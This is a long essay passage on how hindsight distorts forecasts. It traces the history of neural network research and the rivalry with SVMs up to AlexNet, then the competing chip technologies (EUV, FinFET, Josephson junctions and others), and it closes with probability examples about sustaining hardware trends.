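Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, studied the perceptron dispute as a controversy that closed in the late 1960s and reopened 20 years later. He argued that once one side wins, its view comes to look self-evident and people quickly forget how open the question was. This resembles the creeping determinism that Fischhoff measured in individuals, but here textbooks and funding decisions reinforce it.

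Researchers closer to the work interpreted Minsky and Papert's proofs about neural networks in different ways, according to Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). The official history held that the proofs had shown neural networks could make no further progress, so researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify their position and their share of the money. Olazaran also found that people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived.

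Papert (1988) made fun of the new version by retelling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, which reprints part of the essay, the artificial sister wants all of the research money of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name) for herself, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. Papert admitted some hostility behind the book, but said that it had proved much less than people claimed.

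The old version treats the book as a final refutation of neural networks, while the new one blames it for ending research on them. Both give the book more influence than the funding dates support. Triple Ampersand (2020), an online journal, describes how common the official history still is in writing about AI.

Olazaran treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the controversy's ending, so it cannot also explain why that side won. This is reasonable for 1969, when neither side had a machine that worked well outside simple test problems. It is less convincing for 2012, when contest organisers scored every entry on the same pictures and kept the correct answers secret.

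### Revival and a second decline

The revival began with a small meeting that Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised in La Jolla, California, in 1979. In 1986 a group that grew out of it published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*. According to Cardon and colleagues, the group's members chose that name to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism", the older term for the neural network approach.

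The same year, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train a network with several layers. The method works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how much each weight contributed to it. Others had already found versions of it, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974. Cheaper hardware also helped. In the 1960s, researchers had needed access to a few very expensive computers, which the symbolic laboratories largely controlled. During the 1980s, outsiders could buy machines powerful enough for their own experiments.

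By about 1990 neural networks were not a niche method. Olazaran's 1991 thesis has a section called "The neural network explosion". In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, using 9,298 digits from American mail. By 1998 a commercial system built on the same kind of network was reading several million cheques a day. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark presented connectionism as one of the three main approaches to AI.

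The best contemporary evidence for the decline that followed is a 2003 paper by three Microsoft researchers, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been "extremely popular" in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They reported that the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference had remarked in 2000 that, despite the conference's name, submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" or "Bayesian networks" in the title did better.

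The remark is second-hand and includes no figures. It also doesn't prove prejudice, because the rejected papers may have been worse, and researchers with better papers may have learned to leave the phrase out of their titles. But somebody wrote it down nine years before the ImageNet result, so later success cannot have influenced it.

A support vector machine (SVM) learns to separate two groups of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Its main appeal was that its training problem is convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, so the computer is certain to find the best solution. A neural network's training problem has many valleys, and training may end in a poor one. One French neural network researcher told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers had rejected his group's papers for years for that reason.

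In 2007, after NIPS rejected their papers, neural network researchers held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. In a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if a method works in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee, the problem is with the theory.

Some later recollections describe neural networks as more excluded than the documents show. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues in 2018 that nobody who worked on neural networks could publish a paper until 2010. The researcher has some credibility, having belonged to the majority that used other methods, and also remembered that colleagues did not even want to have lunch with LeCun. But Simard and colleagues published a neural network paper at a document analysis conference in 2003, reporting the best result until then on the standard test of handwritten digits.

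The results they collected also help explain why researchers could reasonably disagree. The test, MNIST, has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for scoring. Researchers often add copies of the training digits that they have shifted, rotated, or made wavy to imitate a shaky hand.

| Method | Altered copies | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 1.4% |
| Plain neural network with two layers | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 1.1% |
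| Best SVM | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 0.6% |
| Plain neural network with two layers | Wavy | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | Wavy | 0.4% |

A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns, such as edges, everywhere in an image, so it needs fewer separate weights. When both were trained on the same kind of altered copies of the training images, it tied with the best SVM. It took the record when trained on wavy copies, but Simard and colleagues gave no result for an SVM trained on those. Someone who still preferred SVMs in 2003, with their mathematical guarantee, was therefore not ignoring clear evidence.

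### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of pictures that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began to publish in 2009. Thousands of people hired over the internet sorted the pictures into categories. The yearly ImageNet contest used 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and the contest counted an error if none was right.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two NVIDIA GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven such networks, two of which had also been trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error was 16.4%. A single network had an error of 18.2%, so one network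 trained in less than a week on about $1,000 worth of cards would still have won easily.

The vision researcher interviewed in 2018 remembered these events vividly but not very accurately, and the story had become more dramatic in six years. In the researcher's account, the winning error rate was 17%, the network had 100 million weights, and Krizhevsky was a youngster who knew nothing about computer vision. The ten-point margin was about right. But in 2009 Krizhevsky had published CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that became a standard test in computer vision.

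The result was also less sudden than it seemed to people in computer vision. *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reported an error of 0.35% on MNIST from a plain network without convolution, half the error of the two-layer network of 2003. The 2010 network had many layers and was trained with ordinary backpropagation on many distorted digits, using graphics cards for speed. In 2011 convolutional networks on graphics cards won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. After 2012 the change was quick, and most teams in the next ImageNet contest used convolutional networks.

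### When "niche" was accurate

Cardon and colleagues used citations to estimate the balance between the two traditions. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large index of academic papers. They found 106,278 papers on neural networks using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 on symbolic AI using terms such as "expert system" and "logic programming". They then compared the number of works cited in the two sets for each period from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks led at first, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

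The chart puts neural networks in the lead just when NIPS reviewers were turning against them. Both records can be right, because the chart compares neural networks only with symbolic AI. At NIPS they were competing with SVMs and Bayesian methods, which neither search included. The index also covers engineering and medicine, where people used neural networks as a practical tool regardless of what machine learning theorists thought of them.

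The chart may also reflect some hindsight. It appears to place each cited work at its publication date, while the papers that cite it run up to 2018. If so, every 2016 deep learning paper that cites LeCun's 1989 work makes neural networks look more prominent in 1989. Conference records from the period don't have this problem.

"Niche" is therefore accurate for AI research from about the late 1960s to the early 1980s. It also fairly describes machine learning and computer vision research from the late 1990s to about 2010, although "unfashionable" is safer, because none of this evidence shows what share of researchers worked on neural networks. "Niche" is wrong for the years around 1960, when large conferences included both traditions, and for the decade after 1986. It is also wrong for cheque and postcode reading, where neural networks stayed in use after academic researchers lost interest.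 Even in 2000, a forecaster would have found neural networks in any machine learning textbook.

### Who predicted what

Predictions made before 2012 are better evidence of how foreseeable the success of neural networks was than later accounts are. Two of the best come from a bet at Bell Labs in March 1995, with a dinner as the stake. Larry Jackel, who managed the neural network group, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory explaining why large networks work so well. Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the SVM, bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use networks like those of 1995. LeCun signed as a witness.

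| Source and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reports, 1958 | A machine that recognises its surroundings in about a year, and later one that translates speech | The first failed, and the second took more than 50 years |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Adding layers would lead nowhere | Wrong |
| Researchers' hopes, as reported by Olazaran, 1991 | Success in recognising patterns and speech | Right, about 20 years later |
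| Jackel, 1995 | A theory of large networks by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vapnik, 1995 | No sensible use of 1995-style networks by 2005 | Wrong |
| Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, 2007 | SVMs would not cope with large, complex data, and deep networks would | Right within five years |

Vapnik, the sceptic, lost because banks were still using the networks and because Simard and colleagues had set their record with a simplified version of a 1990s design. Jackel, the supporter, lost because there was still no such theory.

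Yudkowsky was skeptical of neural networks, though he was thinking about the long-term future of AI and was not defending a rival method of his own in the journals. In an October 2007 post, "The 'Outside the Box' Box", he made fun of people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea. He pointed out that they had been around for three decades without producing general intelligence, and added, "Talk about your aging hippies." In other posts he argued that artificial networks resembled the brain only superficially, so the brain's success was no reason to expect theirs.

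His main point in the post, that being different doesn't make an idea good, doesn't depend on neural networks. In 2008 he also wrote that 30 years of failure did not by itself justify any particular conclusion, and he warned that AI might end up with powerful methods, including neural networks, whose workings nobody could inspect. But he clearly did not expect neural networks to be the way to general AI, and they now look like a poor choice of example. His complaint that everyone outside the field was excited about neural networks is also evidence that they were popular there at a time when many people inside the field thought they were finished.

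None of the successful predictions in the table includes a date or an estimate of how much computation success would require. A reader in 2007 who believed Bengio and LeCun could not have worked out from their argument whether the breakthrough would come in five years or 25. Moravec at least offered a way to estimate the timing, by tying progress in AI to the price of hardware.

### Two explanations written afterwards

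Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, explained the success in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while. Then computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it does better. His examples include chess, where programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those based on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat those that relied on hand-written knowledge of words and sounds.

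Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which the computers of the 1980s and 1990s did slowly because they were designed to carry out varied instructions one after another. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, which need the same simple calculation for many points on a screen, and these chips turned out to suit neural networks well.

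Sutton and Hooker agree that neural networks needed far more computation than researchers had in 1990, but they disagree about what would have happened without video games. Sutton's argument implies that neural networks would still have become the standard method, only later. Hooker's argument allows that another method could have become standard instead and attracted the money, the software and eventually the specialised chips.

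Without graphics cards, a small university group might have had to wait until between 2022 and 2033 to train AlexNet. Cardon and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which graphics cards trained a network up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor, a gap of just over six doublings. Simard and colleagues noted in 2003 that hardware had become about 32 times faster in eight years, or one doubling every 1.6 years. At that rate, ordinary processors would have needed another ten years to catch up. At the slower rate that Coyle and Hampton found for processor price-performance between 2005 and 2015, they would have needed about 21.

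A rich company could have trained a large neural network sooner by using many ordinary processors. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in YouTube frames. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics cards. This fits Sutton's view that hardware affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they did. But Google's managers might have been less willing to pay for 16,000 cores if neural networks had not already begun to do well on graphics cards in other laboratories.

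Another difficulty for Hooker's explanation is that graphics cards also helped the rival method. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues trained SVMs on a graphics card 9 to 35 times faster than with a standard program on an ordinary processor. That gain is smaller than 70-fold, but large enough to suggest that hardware alone does not explain why neural networks won. Neural networks also made better use of very large sets of examples.

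Her argument is stronger for the earlier period. In a LessWrong discussion of *the perceptron controversy*, one commenter considers what neural networks would have needed to succeed 20 years earlier. Early computers saved on very expensive silicon by reusing one small arithmetic circuit for everything. Special hardware for a network would have needed many such circuits working at once, and few people could have afforded it. Symbolic AI had a similar problem in the 1980s, when its companies sold programs that ran on costly specialised workstations. The market collapsed as ordinary personal computers became popular.

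### Whether anyone could have tested them in advance

Sutton's rule was tested to some extent, in a general form, before 2012. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained four simple methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", and increased the training text from a million words to a billion. All four kept improving. In 2003 Simard and colleagues cited related work by Banko and Brill when they wrote that the quality of a learned system depends mainly on the size and quality of its training set. They also suggested that some complicated tricks for training networks had been needed only because computers were slow.

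Using Sutton's rule to pick a winner is much harder. In 2003 John Koza and colleagues made nearly the same case for genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by combining and mutating the best ones. They reported that its results improved substantially with each of five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. Genetic programming was general and used all the computation available, but it did not become the standard method. Anyone who applied the rule in 2003 would have had at least two candidates.

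A forecaster could have narrowed the choice of method by working out how each one's computation grows with the number of training examples. The most popular kind of SVM, in its basic form, compares every training example with every other. That takes 3.6 billion comparisons for the 60,000 digits in MNIST and 1.44 trillion for ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, or 400 times as many for 20 times the examples. A neural network of fixed size needs only 20 times the computation for each pass through the data. Programmers can avoid many of the SVM's comparisons, but the difference was already visible in the 1990s, and Bengio and LeCun made similar arguments in 2007. The difference favored neural networks over SVMs for large datasets, though not over every other method.

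A forecaster could also have applied Hooker's explanation in advance by listing the methods that researchers were considering, measuring how much faster each ran on the newest hardware, and betting on the one that gained most. In 2005 Steinkraus, Simard and Ian Buck reported that a graphics card trained a small network about three times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have persuaded hardly anyone to bet on neural networks. The 70-fold speedup reported in 2009 should have been enough. The test would have worked, but with only about three years' notice.

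### What the case implies for hardware projections

The history of neural networks gives a 30-year forecaster some reasons to be cautious about inferring that cheaper computation will lead to more capable machines. It is not evidence about whether transistors will keep shrinking.

A projection based on transistor counts would have put the breakthrough much too late. LeCun's digit network of 1989 had about 65,000 connections. Training it took three days on a Sun workstation and about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, estimated from the number of digits processed. AlexNet used seven million times as much computation in less than twice the time, so its hardware did useful work nearly four million times as fast. That is a doubling about every 13 months for 23 years. At one doubling every two years, the same increase would have taken until about 2033.

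The difference came from rising clock speeds before about 2005 and from the switch to GPUs. A gain this large also requires work that suits the chip. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. That was only about 2,900 times faster than the original, because he didn't use a GPU and the network was too small to need one. Not all the progress came from hardware, since he also used newer training methods to cut the network's errors by about 60% without more data.

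Another problem is that nobody in 1989 knew to aim for 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and even a perfect hardware projection would not have provided that target. It also would not have predicted ImageNet, which depended on the internet for both its pictures and the workers who labeled them. Researchers had a method for training deep networks for 26 years before the 2012 contest, and for much of that time the best-informed people disagreed about whether more computation would help. We can also infer little from one famous success about how often such methods eventually work, because methods that went unproven for just as long and never worked do not have histories like this one.

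Specialised AI chips may also be of little use for the next important method. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which Hinton proposed as an improvement on convolutional networks and which run poorly on existing chips.

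## The chip technologies that won, the rivals that failed, and what hindsight hides

A succession of technologies produced the smooth curve that transistor counts have followed for half a century. Whenever one way of making chips neared its limits, manufacturers usually had to choose its replacement from several that had never worked outside a laboratory. Extreme ultraviolet lithography and the fin-shaped transistor were two of the choices that succeeded. The curve does not show the alternatives that failed, although companies spent very large sums on them too.

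### How far ordinary light could go

Chip makers print circuits by lithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, called resist, and shine light through a patterned plate, called a mask. A lens then projects the pattern onto the resist. The smallest detail it can print is

resolution = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends mainly on the resist and the manufacturing process.

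According to Bowden (2004), engineers in the early 1970s believed that optical lithography would never print details smaller than about 2 micrometres. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reconstructs how experts later in that decade estimated a similar limit.

1. They took *k* to be about 1.
2. Manufacturers wanted the image to stay sharp over a depth of three times the smallest detail, to leave a margin for error. The depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture². Setting this equal to three times the resolution gives an aperture of 0.167.
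3. They thought the shortest practical wavelength was about 240 nanometres. Dividing 240 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres.

The formula was correct, but its inputs changed. By about 1990, lens makers had raised the aperture to 0.43, better resists had lowered *k* to 0.8 in factories, and manufacturers had learned to work with a shallower depth of focus. The experts lowered their estimate of the limit to 0.2 micrometres and expected another technology to replace light within three or four years, but they were wrong again.

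Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced light on schedule, historians could have explained the change as a simple result of their shorter wavelength. She warns of the "seductive clarity" of such explanations in hindsight.

X-ray lithography was the favourite to replace light for much of this period. It used X-rays to cast the shadow of a mask, held just above the wafer, onto the resist. A trade magazine called it "Optical's Heir" in 1982, and by 1994 IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on it. Electron beams also gave finer detail than light. Fabian Pease, who reviewed both efforts, notes that researchers had made a 10-nanometre feature with an electron beam by 1963. But drawing a whole chip with a beam is slow, and neither method replaced light.

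Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, kept light in use after 2000. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but manufacturers reached 1.35 with water. With 193-nanometre light and a *k* of 0.28, an aperture of 1.35 gives a resolution of about 40 nanometres, 36 times finer than the limit calculated in the 1970s.

The industry had been preparing to switch to 157-nanometre light instead, but it never reached production. Trybula, of the chip makers' research consortium SEMATECH, wrote in an editorial that immersion had dominated the past year's research and was changing too fast to summarise. Manufacturers later printed even smaller features by building up a single pattern in several steps. Flagello's *Forecasting Optical Lithography* reports that factories were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength across, or just under 10 nanometres.

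### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and reflects at most about 70% of the light. At most about 12% is left after six reflections and 6% after eight, so the machine needs an extremely bright source.

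Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began working on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography because he was having so much trouble making masks for X-ray lithography. He printed his first pattern in 1985 and presented it in 1986. Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, recalls that people seemed unwilling to believe him and treated it as "a big fish story". He published this account well before EUV reached a factory, so he wasn't writing with knowledge of its eventual success, although inventors do enjoy telling stories about being doubted. In the late 1980s only three institutes were working on the method.

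The mirrors were one reason for doubt, because around 1990 the best manufacturers could shape their surfaces only to within about 8 nanometres, and a practical machine needed 0.5. Manufacturers reached 0.3 nanometres in 2000, after opticians had found better ways to measure the surfaces.

Researchers first called extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography a kind of soft X-ray lithography. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, in Chip History's *Nat Ceglio*, says they began calling it "EUV" in the mid-1990s because managers rejected anything with "x-ray" in its name. So a historian could count EUV as a rival that beat X-ray lithography or as a version of it that succeeded.

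In November 1997, leading researchers met in Colorado to discuss what should replace light. Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998) describes five candidates. The last column of the table shows what happened later.

| Candidate | Main supporters | Position in 1997 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays through a full-size mask | IBM, Mitsubishi | Most highly developed | Never became standard |
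| SCALPEL, which projects electrons through a mask | Lucent | Most votes in an informal poll | Abandoned |
| Ion beams | Siemens | Lowest projected cost | Abandoned |
| Several electron beams drawing directly | None named | Highest projected cost | Never became standard |
| EUV | Intel and partners | Needed elaborate masks and a new kind of resist | Volume production around 2019 |

Printing one layer of a chip with the existing light-based method cost less than $25, while projected costs for the candidates to replace it ran from $50 to more than $160. The reporters thought there might be no suitable successor to light. Immersion lithography, which the industry mostly relied on for the next two decades, was not among the candidates because the meeting was about replacing light-based printing rather than improving it.

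At the next workshop, in December 1998, the experts changed their preferences and ranked EUV first and SCALPEL second. *Favored SCALPEL's continued progress* (1999) reports that the workshop still recommended SCALPEL for further funding. Harriott (1998) had just argued in *SCALPEL* that it could enter production with the 130-nanometre generation, which factories reached in about 2001. Electronic Design's *Lithographers Look To EUV And EPL For Future Solutions* (2000) reports that a year after the workshop, the researchers gave up on choosing a single standard and agreed to keep developing several methods. A well-informed engineer could therefore have named EUV as the leading candidate 20 years before it reached factories, but could not have known that it would work.

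In 2005 the industry roadmap still scheduled EUV lithography for 2009. Kinoshita reported that light sources produced about 10 watts, while a machine processing 100 wafers an hour needed 115. In 2018, Haga's *The Early Days of R&D on EUV Lithography and Future Expectations* still described the technology as "soon" ready for mass production. Samsung and TSMC began using it in volume around 2019, ten years late, with sources of about 250 watts. Transistor density kept rising in the meantime only because chipmakers used immersion lithography for much longer than planned.

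EUV's success also shows that a rule Pease drew from the earlier failures, that a new technology must be ten times better than the one it replaces, is too strict when applied to resolution. In a single exposure, EUV machines print details only about three times finer than immersion machines do. They still won, partly because one EUV exposure could replace several immersion exposures.

### The fin-shaped transistor

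A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that switches the current on and off. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel. If the channel is very short, current leaks underneath, where the gate has little control. In a FinFET, or fin-shaped transistor, the channel is a thin upright ridge, and the gate wraps over its top and both sides. Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the flat design to pressing on a garden hose lying on a soggy lawn. Pinching the hose from both sides stops the water much more easily.

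Digh Hisamoto and colleagues in Japan had built a transistor of this kind in 1989. They called it DELTA, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and Hu's group later named the design FinFET. In 1996 the Pentagon's DARPA asked for ideas for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres. The industry was then making 250-nanometre transistors, and people generally believed that transistors could not shrink below 100 nanometres.

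Hu tells the rest in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). He wrote the proposal by hand on a flight to Japan. It contained two designs, the FinFET and a transistor that kept the channel flat but put it in an extremely thin film of silicon on an insulator. DARPA awarded the contract in 1997, and the group published a working FinFET in 1999. Within months, Intel invited Hu to visit. When people asked how long the FinFET would take to reach production, he said about ten years.

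On 4 May 2011 Intel announced that it would use the FinFET design in its 22-nanometre processors. Rhodes (2011), in *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*, reports that the company called this the most radical shift in semiconductor technology in 50 years. The processors went on sale in 2012.

The FinFET was much easier to foresee than EUV, since chip makers took it seriously at once and Hu's estimate was nearly right. But he recalled the estimate after it had come true. He also remembered the industry roadmap listing only two likely successors to the flat transistor from 2002 onwards, both of them his own designs. The 2001 edition lists five. He may have been thinking of a later edition, or he may have forgotten the designs that lost, which is a kind of forgetting that makes past choices look obvious.

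### Well-funded rivals that failed

Three IBM researchers, Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2023), write in *Superconductivity at IBM* that the company ran the two largest industrial programmes to build a superconducting computer. The second programme used Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. Below a threshold temperature close to absolute zero, current crosses the insulator without resistance, and a small signal can switch the junction out of this state in less than a billionth of a second.

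*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) traces IBM's Josephson project through the company's archives. At its peak in the early 1980s, the project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year, a quarter of which came from the US National Security Agency. In 1980 an internal study estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. Silicon had improved more than anyone expected when the project began, and 12 of the 15 members of a review group voted to cancel. IBM instead appointed a new director and gave him two years. A second study found the technology even less competitive, and IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983, after spending roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

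The junctions themselves worked. Late in the project, IBM's engineers found a more reliable design using niobium, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will the NSA Finally Build Its Superconducting Spy Computer?* A Japanese government laboratory kept working with niobium and, according to Tech Monitor, claimed to have built a complete computer from 26,000 junctions on four chips that ran a billion instructions a second. Japan's programme nevertheless ended in 1989 for the same reason as IBM's.

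People later remembered some IBM physicists as having known all along that Josephson computing would fail. One of them, Robert Keyes, became famous for dismissing rivals to the transistor. But Mody found that in 1975 Keyes had called Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for a much larger and faster computer.

Gallium arsenide was another candidate, and in 1986 Physics Today named it among the materials that might replace silicon in computers. Electrons move through it several times faster than through silicon. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray built his Cray-3 from it, but his company delivered only one machine and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide is brittle and expensive and, unlike silicon, doesn't form a good natural insulator. Although it failed as a processor material, manufacturers use it in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones.

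Bubble memory stored bits as tiny magnetised spots that moved through a thin film. It kept its data without power and had no moving parts. Intel and Texas Instruments were selling it by the end of the 1970s, but hard disks and ordinary memory chips then became cheaper so quickly that few customers wanted it.

In 1990 Rolf Landauer, known for the Landauer limit, listed Josephson logic, bubble memory and the battery-powered car as discarded technologies that had deserved a proper trial. He added that a decision to drop a technology might not be permanent. Carmakers now sell millions of battery-powered cars, so a list of failed technologies can become outdated.

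### What became of the candidates of 2001

Stories about individual technologies cannot show how often such bets succeed. That takes a list written in advance, like Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of 1967. *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001), part of the ITRS industry roadmap, includes one. The list was meant to "cast a broad net", and including an idea did not mean endorsing it. The table compares the list's 22 entries, in four groups, with what manufacturers sell in 2026.

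| Group | Entries | Now mainstream | Now in niche products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor structures | 5 | FinFET; strained silicon or silicon-germanium | Ultra-thin silicon on an insulator |
| Memory | 5 | None | Magnetic; phase-change; nanocrystal |
| Logic devices to replace the transistor | 6 | None | None |
| Architectures | 6 | Stacking chips in three dimensions | None |
| Total | 22 | 3 | 4 |

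Of the 22 entries, 3 (14%) became mainstream within 25 years. Including niche products raises this to 7 (32%). Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, vertical transistors count as a failure because no processor uses them, but modern flash memory stacks its cells along vertical channels. Some ideas also appear more than once, and merging the repeats changes the mainstream share to 3 of 19 (16%).

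The list omits new materials for ordinary transistors, which another chapter covered. One of these, a better insulator under the gate, entered production in 2007. Modest changes like this probably succeed more often than the entries on the list did.

The differences between the groups matter more than the total. Two of the five transistor structures succeeded, and both were ways of improving silicon. None of the six devices meant to replace the transistor did so, although the editors classed all six as having already worked in demonstrations. The six included single-electron transistors, carbon nanotubes, logic made from single molecules and a newer kind of Josephson logic. Six failures are not strong evidence that such devices never succeed. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, all six would fail 53% of the time.

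Neither demonstrations nor enthusiasm reliably indicated which technologies would succeed. One of the two papers the editors cited as evidence for a molecular transistor came from Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs. *Science* retracted it in 2002 after an investigation found that he had fabricated data. Carbon nanotubes had better evidence and a large following. NISTEP, a Japanese science-policy institute, reports that people stood to hear a nanotube talk at a leading conference, although an earlier part of the same session had filled only half the seats.

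Later editions added more candidates. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) evaluated logic based on electron spin, excitons and tiny magnets, among others, and none of these three is in mainstream processors. The 2013 edition still listed finding a replacement for digital silicon as a long-term goal.

### Why most winners can begin as long shots

A neglected idea can be unlikely to win even if most winners, like EUV and neural networks, were once neglected. The histories of those two can therefore make backing neglected ideas look more promising than it is. An example with invented numbers shows why.

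Suppose that a field has 200 minority ideas and 5 popular ones, and that 9 of the minority ideas and 1 of the popular ones eventually succeed.

- Of the 10 winners, 9 were minority ideas, which is 90%.
- Of the 200 minority ideas, 9 won, which is 4.5%.
- Of the 5 popular ideas, 1 won, which is 20%.

Someone who reads only the histories of winners sees the 90% figure because of a selection effect, since those histories leave out the 191 minority ideas that failed. The 4.5% figure is the relevant one for choosing what to back today, and in this example a popular idea would be the better choice. The example shows that the true figure can't be worked out from the 90%, but not that it is near 4.5%.

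### Many candidates and shared obstacles

Anyone projecting a trend has a good reply to this. An investor has to pick the winner, but a trend continues if any candidate succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology is reaching its limits and 20 independent candidates could replace it, each with a 5% chance of success.

1. Each candidate fails with a probability of 95%.
2. All 20 fail with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%.
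3. At least one succeeds with a probability of 64%.

A trend can therefore be fairly likely to continue even if each technology that might sustain it is unlikely to succeed. But a 30-year projection may need several replacement technologies. If each replacement has a 64% chance of arriving, the chance of getting three in a row is 0.64³, or 26%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each candidate succeeds or fails independently, but real candidates often face the same obstacle. Every method at the 1997 lithography meeting had trouble with the resist, and four of the five needed difficult new masks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle stops all 20 candidates, and that each has a 10% chance of succeeding if it doesn't. Each candidate's overall chance is still 5%.

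| Assumption | One replacement | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates independent | 64% | 26% |
| A new possible obstacle each time | 44% | 8% |
| One obstacle, present or absent all three times | 44% | 34% |

Shared obstacles lower the chance of each replacement from 64% to 44%. The chance of three replacements in a row also depends on whether the obstacle is new each time. If the same obstacle would block every replacement, one success proves that it is absent and raises the chance of the next success to 88%. A long record is most informative in this case. If the obstacles are new each time, as they may be when transistors approach the size of atoms, past successes provide no information about the next obstacle.

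Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide and bubble memory all lost because existing technology kept improving, and those same improvements kept hardware progress going. Such failures are weak evidence about what would happen if silicon stalled, because rivals would then face a weaker competitor and might attract more money. But they would still have to catch up with decades of investment in silicon factories.

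A replacement also has to arrive on time. EUV was ten years late, and immersion lithography happened to fill the gap. Hard disks had no such substitute when their new recording method was late, and prices fell far more slowly than forecast. The trend in clock speeds ended altogether, despite a published list of possible successor technologies. The 2001 roadmap listed Josephson logic at more than 100 GHz, still many times faster than any desktop processor.

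### Two opposite errors

Hindsight can distort a hardware projection in two directions. One error is to treat the trend's past survival as assured. Somebody who looks back at three successful replacements may think the chance of all three succeeding was close to 100%, when it was 26% in the example with independent candidates. They will then think the next three are nearly certain too. In 1997, immersion lithography was not on the list of successors, EUV had lost a poll and the FinFET existed mainly as a research proposal, though all three now look like the natural next steps.

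The opposite error comes from comparing today's candidates with technologies that have already succeeded. Every technology now in a factory has solved its main problems, while stacked transistors, reversible computing and other possible successors have not. A reviewer could examine 20 candidates and correctly judge that each will probably fail. But the reviewer would be wrong to conclude that all 20 will fail, because the chance of that in the same example is only 36%.

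It is fairer to compare today's candidates with the winners at the same age. In 2005, 20 years after EUV first printed a pattern, its light source had less than a tenth of the power it needed. An unsolved problem of that size is therefore no reason to rule out a candidate today, though the candidate may still fail, as SCALPEL and ion beams never solved their own serious problems.

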